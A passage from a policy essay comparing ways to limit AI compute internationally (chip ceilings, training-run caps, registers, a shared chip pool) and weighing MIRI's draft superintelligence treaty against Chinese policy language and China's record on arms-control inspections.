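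**An equal ceiling** of 3 million chips is the most literal version of "equal rules". A would have to give up 7 million chips, and B could add 1 million. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, A's surplus would have cost about $220 billion. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this. China might not be enthusiastic either, since it would have to stop expanding at the ceiling. An equal ceiling for each country would also be unequal per person, and a per-person ceiling would give India about as much as China.

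**A cap on each training run** would not reduce either side's stock of chips. If A used all its chips for 90 days, it could in principle put 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP into one model, against 5.4 × 10^27 for B. The cap would limit both to 10^25 FLOP per run, so A could no longer use its larger stock to train a larger model than B, though it could still carry out five times as many permitted runs. The cap would respect an equal right to develop AI if that right means only equal treatment, but not if it means freedom from limits.

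The cap would be hard to verify. By the formula given earlier, 100,000 chips, or 1% of A's stock and 5% of B's, reach 10^25 FLOP in just over three days. A developer could break the cap in that time and then return the chips to ordinary work, so occasional visits would be useless and inspectors would have to monitor workloads continuously. The cap fits China's wording on equality well, but the need for constant monitoring makes it hardest to reconcile with the wording on sovereignty.

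Some proposals supplement a cap on runs with a limit on the speed of a single cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten list two, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. The lower equals about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and President Biden's order required reports on clusters faster than the higher. An inspector could check the size of a cluster without seeing its workload, which would make the rule easier for Beijing to accept. But developers may learn to combine distant clusters into one large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this problem for any rule that exempts small sites.

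**A registration threshold** conflicts with almost nothing in the Chinese texts, and TC260 proposed a domestic version in 2024. Each government could keep its own register and exchange summaries with the other. Both would then know which companies were training the largest models, which they would need to know for any later cap.

**A shared pool** of chips under an international body needs an extra rule to limit anything. Suppose A and B each contribute a tenth of their chips. The pool then holds 1.2 million, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four weeks. If countries could still train at any scale at home, the pool would just be a public service. If they agreed to carry out runs above 10^25 FLOP only in the pool, the agreement would cap training elsewhere at that level and put larger runs under supervision.

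China's language about access and equal opportunities suits this design better than a plain cap, because a Brazilian or Kenyan laboratory could apply to use the pool. The problem is who would run it, since WAICO has no power to license training runs and the United States is not a member. Both sides would also have to trust the sequence in which chips were transferred. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but wanted controls in place before it gave up its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed.

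### The draft agreement from MIRI

The level of a cap matters as much as its form. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a cap, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would reach the lowest cap in eight hours and the highest in eleven months.

The cap of 10^24 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. Their draft is the most detailed published proposal on computing power, so it best shows where a strict limit would conflict with Chinese policy.

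The draft caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models at 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side may refuse. The developer must show the inspectors all its code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The 10^24 cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap.

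A second set of rules covers chips. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared. Governments have 120 days to locate these clusters and submit a register of chip types, quantities, locations and, where available, serial numbers, which they must update every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. The researchers chose 16 chips because that many would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even at the fast rate they assume (half the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers). They say that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

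Inspectors would check the chips much as in Koopmanschap and Barten's regime, possibly with remote shutdown added. The United States and China would also run their own intelligence operations, and each would promise not to obstruct the other's satellites.

### Which articles Beijing could accept

| Article | Provision | Conflict with Chinese wording | Possible redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Council of the United States and China, each with a veto | "Exclusive groups"; UN as main channel | Larger council linked to the UN |
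| IV | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; joint approval from 10^22 | Equal opportunities, for countries without large models | Higher cap; international inspectors |
| V | Register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Little, apart from sovereignty | Start with the largest sites |
| VI | Monitoring of chip plants; possible limits on output | Expansion; stable supply chains | Keep the monitoring, drop the limits |
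| VII | Continuous checks, possibly with remote shutdown | Objection to backdoors | Cameras and inspectors only |
| VIII | Ban on research into better general AI methods and AI chips | Support for efficient algorithms and low-power chips | Very little |
| X | Inspections of suspected sites, if the council agrees | Little, since China has a veto | Not needed |
| XII | Sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Sovereignty; "unilateral coercive measures" | Require a Security Council decision |
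| XV | A country that leaves must give up its large clusters | Sovereignty | Longer notice, continued inspection |

Article III is easier to change than it looks. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the council 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference in which every country has one vote elects the other ten. This is much closer to what Chinese diplomats ask for. But most of the council's decisions, including whether to inspect a suspected site, need only a majority, so China could no longer block an inspection on its own territory. Beijing would have to choose between the inclusive kind of body it recommends to others and the veto it would have in a council of two.

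Article VIII is the biggest obstacle to writing the draft in China's terms. China's 2025 plan promoted "low-power chips and efficient algorithms", and the draft would restrict research on both. It would also restrict advances in making AI chips while Beijing is trying to replace American ones. The researchers justify the article with an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after three years produce what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, and the cap would have lost most of its effect. A drafter could remove the research restrictions to please Beijing, but would then have to lower the cap every year, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

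China would find Article XII nearly as hard to accept. Under it, a member could strike a data centre in another country, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. China generally insists that the use of force needs the approval of the Security Council, where it has a veto. A redraft requiring that approval would satisfy the Chinese texts, but any permanent member, or a friend of one, could then be reasonably confident that nobody would enforce the treaty against it.

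The draft also depends on Chinese and American leaders both coming to fear extinction from AI, which the researchers concede was not true in mid-2025. It assumes that China would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. The researchers expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, and they estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. The upper figure is half of B's stock in the invented case.

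Two of their suggestions would trouble Beijing before negotiations began. The researchers recommend that governments act now to keep advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries. China already complains about this policy, and including it would make a proposal for joint limits look less mutual. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, they suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Beijing has tolerated that agreement for decades, but it was never required to sign it.

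The researchers do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe early stages consisting of a joint declaration, secure communication between officials, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. None of these conflicts with the Chinese texts. Together they amount to little more than a registration threshold and a communication channel, parts of which already exist on paper.

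### What China has let inspectors see

The draft mostly cites American and Soviet treaties as precedents for inspection. China's record on inspection is mixed and fits some of the five designs much better than others.

China's best precedent for accepting inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined at the start, in 1997. China declared its former weapons plants and has since received hundreds of international inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical factories, which, like data centres, belong to companies with trade secrets. Any member may also demand a sudden "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop it. On paper, this is a stronger inspection rule than the one in MIRI's draft, which would let China veto an inspection, though no member has ever used the challenge procedure.

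In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and Washington did not apologise. China still ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention less than four years later. It evidently resented an accusation by one powerful country but accepted a common procedure that covers every member, and it could make the same distinction about chips.

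Nuclear safeguards are a weaker precedent. As one of the five recognised nuclear powers, China is exempt from compulsory inspections, but it volunteers a list of civilian sites, and the IAEA selects a few to inspect. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol that gives the agency more information. But China also used to report its stock of civilian plutonium each year under voluntary guidelines, and it stopped after reporting the figures for 2016. Those reports were the closest thing China has had to a chip register, so their end is a bad sign for voluntary inventories.

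In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. During the negotiations it tried to make on-site inspections harder to approve, and settled for a rule requiring 30 of 51 votes. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. It cannot enter into force without both, so nobody can order an inspection.

The resulting gap has become a problem. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Washington accuses China of setting off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020. CNN reported in October that the Trump administration had discussed mutual visits to test sites and that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal. At the UN that month, the American delegation dismissed the ban as "an illusion created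 by an unverifiable treaty". If the administration considers a ban on nuclear tests unverifiable, even though seismometers can often detect them from thousands of kilometres away, it would hardly trust a cap on training runs without inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

China has been least willing to negotiate about numbers of weapons. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) describes China's long-standing argument that its arsenal is too far behind Russia's and the United States' for it to join arms talks. In October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it unfair to expect China to take part on the same terms. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420.

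That position softened a little in November. When Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their statement contained no steps towards limits, but Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. Trump said the same day that the Chinese would stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons. If that is accurate, China still sets the condition in private. The last formal nuclear talks between China and the United States, in November 2023, were not followed by more because Beijing was angry about American arms sales to Taiwan. A treaty on compute could stall for the same reason.

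If Beijing reasons about chips as it does about warheads, it would reject a freeze on stocks and accept an equal ceiling only after large American cuts. A cap on training runs is more like the nuclear test ban, because it restricts an activity without limiting how much each country may own. Advance notice of large runs also has precedents. China and Russia have notified each other of ballistic missile launches under a 2009 agreement, and China gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in 2024.

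### The lock-in objection

A Chinese negotiator could object that any limit signed now would make the American lead permanent. That is true of a freeze on stocks of computing power, but whether it is true of a cap on training runs depends on how high the cap is.

Suppose that country A's largest model took 10^27 FLOP to train and country B's took 10^26. Under a cap of 10^24, neither could train another model that large, but A could keep using its better model indefinitely, so B would stay behind. Under a cap of 10^27, A would have to stop scaling up, while B could use ten times as much compute as before and match A's largest model in training compute. As the country behind, China has good reason to prefer a cap at the frontier. Supporters of strict limits would reply that the existing frontier may already be dangerous, and Washington would complain that it was being asked to wait while China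 caught up.

American critics make the reverse objection, that a cap would give up America's technological lead. MIRI's researchers partly agree, and list this loss among the drawbacks of their own draft. The two objections can both be right, because a low cap preserves the lead in existing models but removes the larger lead that America's stock of chips would otherwise produce over the following years. Without a limit, the United States, with five times as many chips as China, can keep training larger models, so China should compare a cap with the gap it expects in five years as well as with today's.

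Catching up may also take longer than either side expects. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, the follower has less to absorb, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, which should reassure Washington and disappoint Beijing. Gan also finds that a pause becomes less stable as computing power grows, because a side that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In one numerical example, cooperation can last about 19 months. It can last about 25 months if both sides do matching safety research that the other can verify, and about 32 if monitoring also costs half as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism matters for the choice of limit. A cap that lets chip stocks grow is much easier to write in China's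 terms than a limit on stocks, but it would probably not last as long.

The test ban is the best evidence that China can accept a rule that preserves another country's advantage. When China signed in 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, and the ban made that difference in experience permanent. But China had finished a final series of tests two months earlier and believed its weapons were enough to deter an attack. It may likewise want to be confident that its AI models are good enough before it agrees to stop making them larger.

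Washington could make an earlier agreement more attractive by lifting its chip controls when a cap took effect, or by giving Chinese users access to the best existing American models. Both would be major concessions. Setting a fixed date to review the cap would be a smaller one, and it would help because countries rarely accept an inferior position for long. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. By the mid-1930s it was demanding equality, and when the others refused, it left the treaty and built ships without regard to the treaty's limits.
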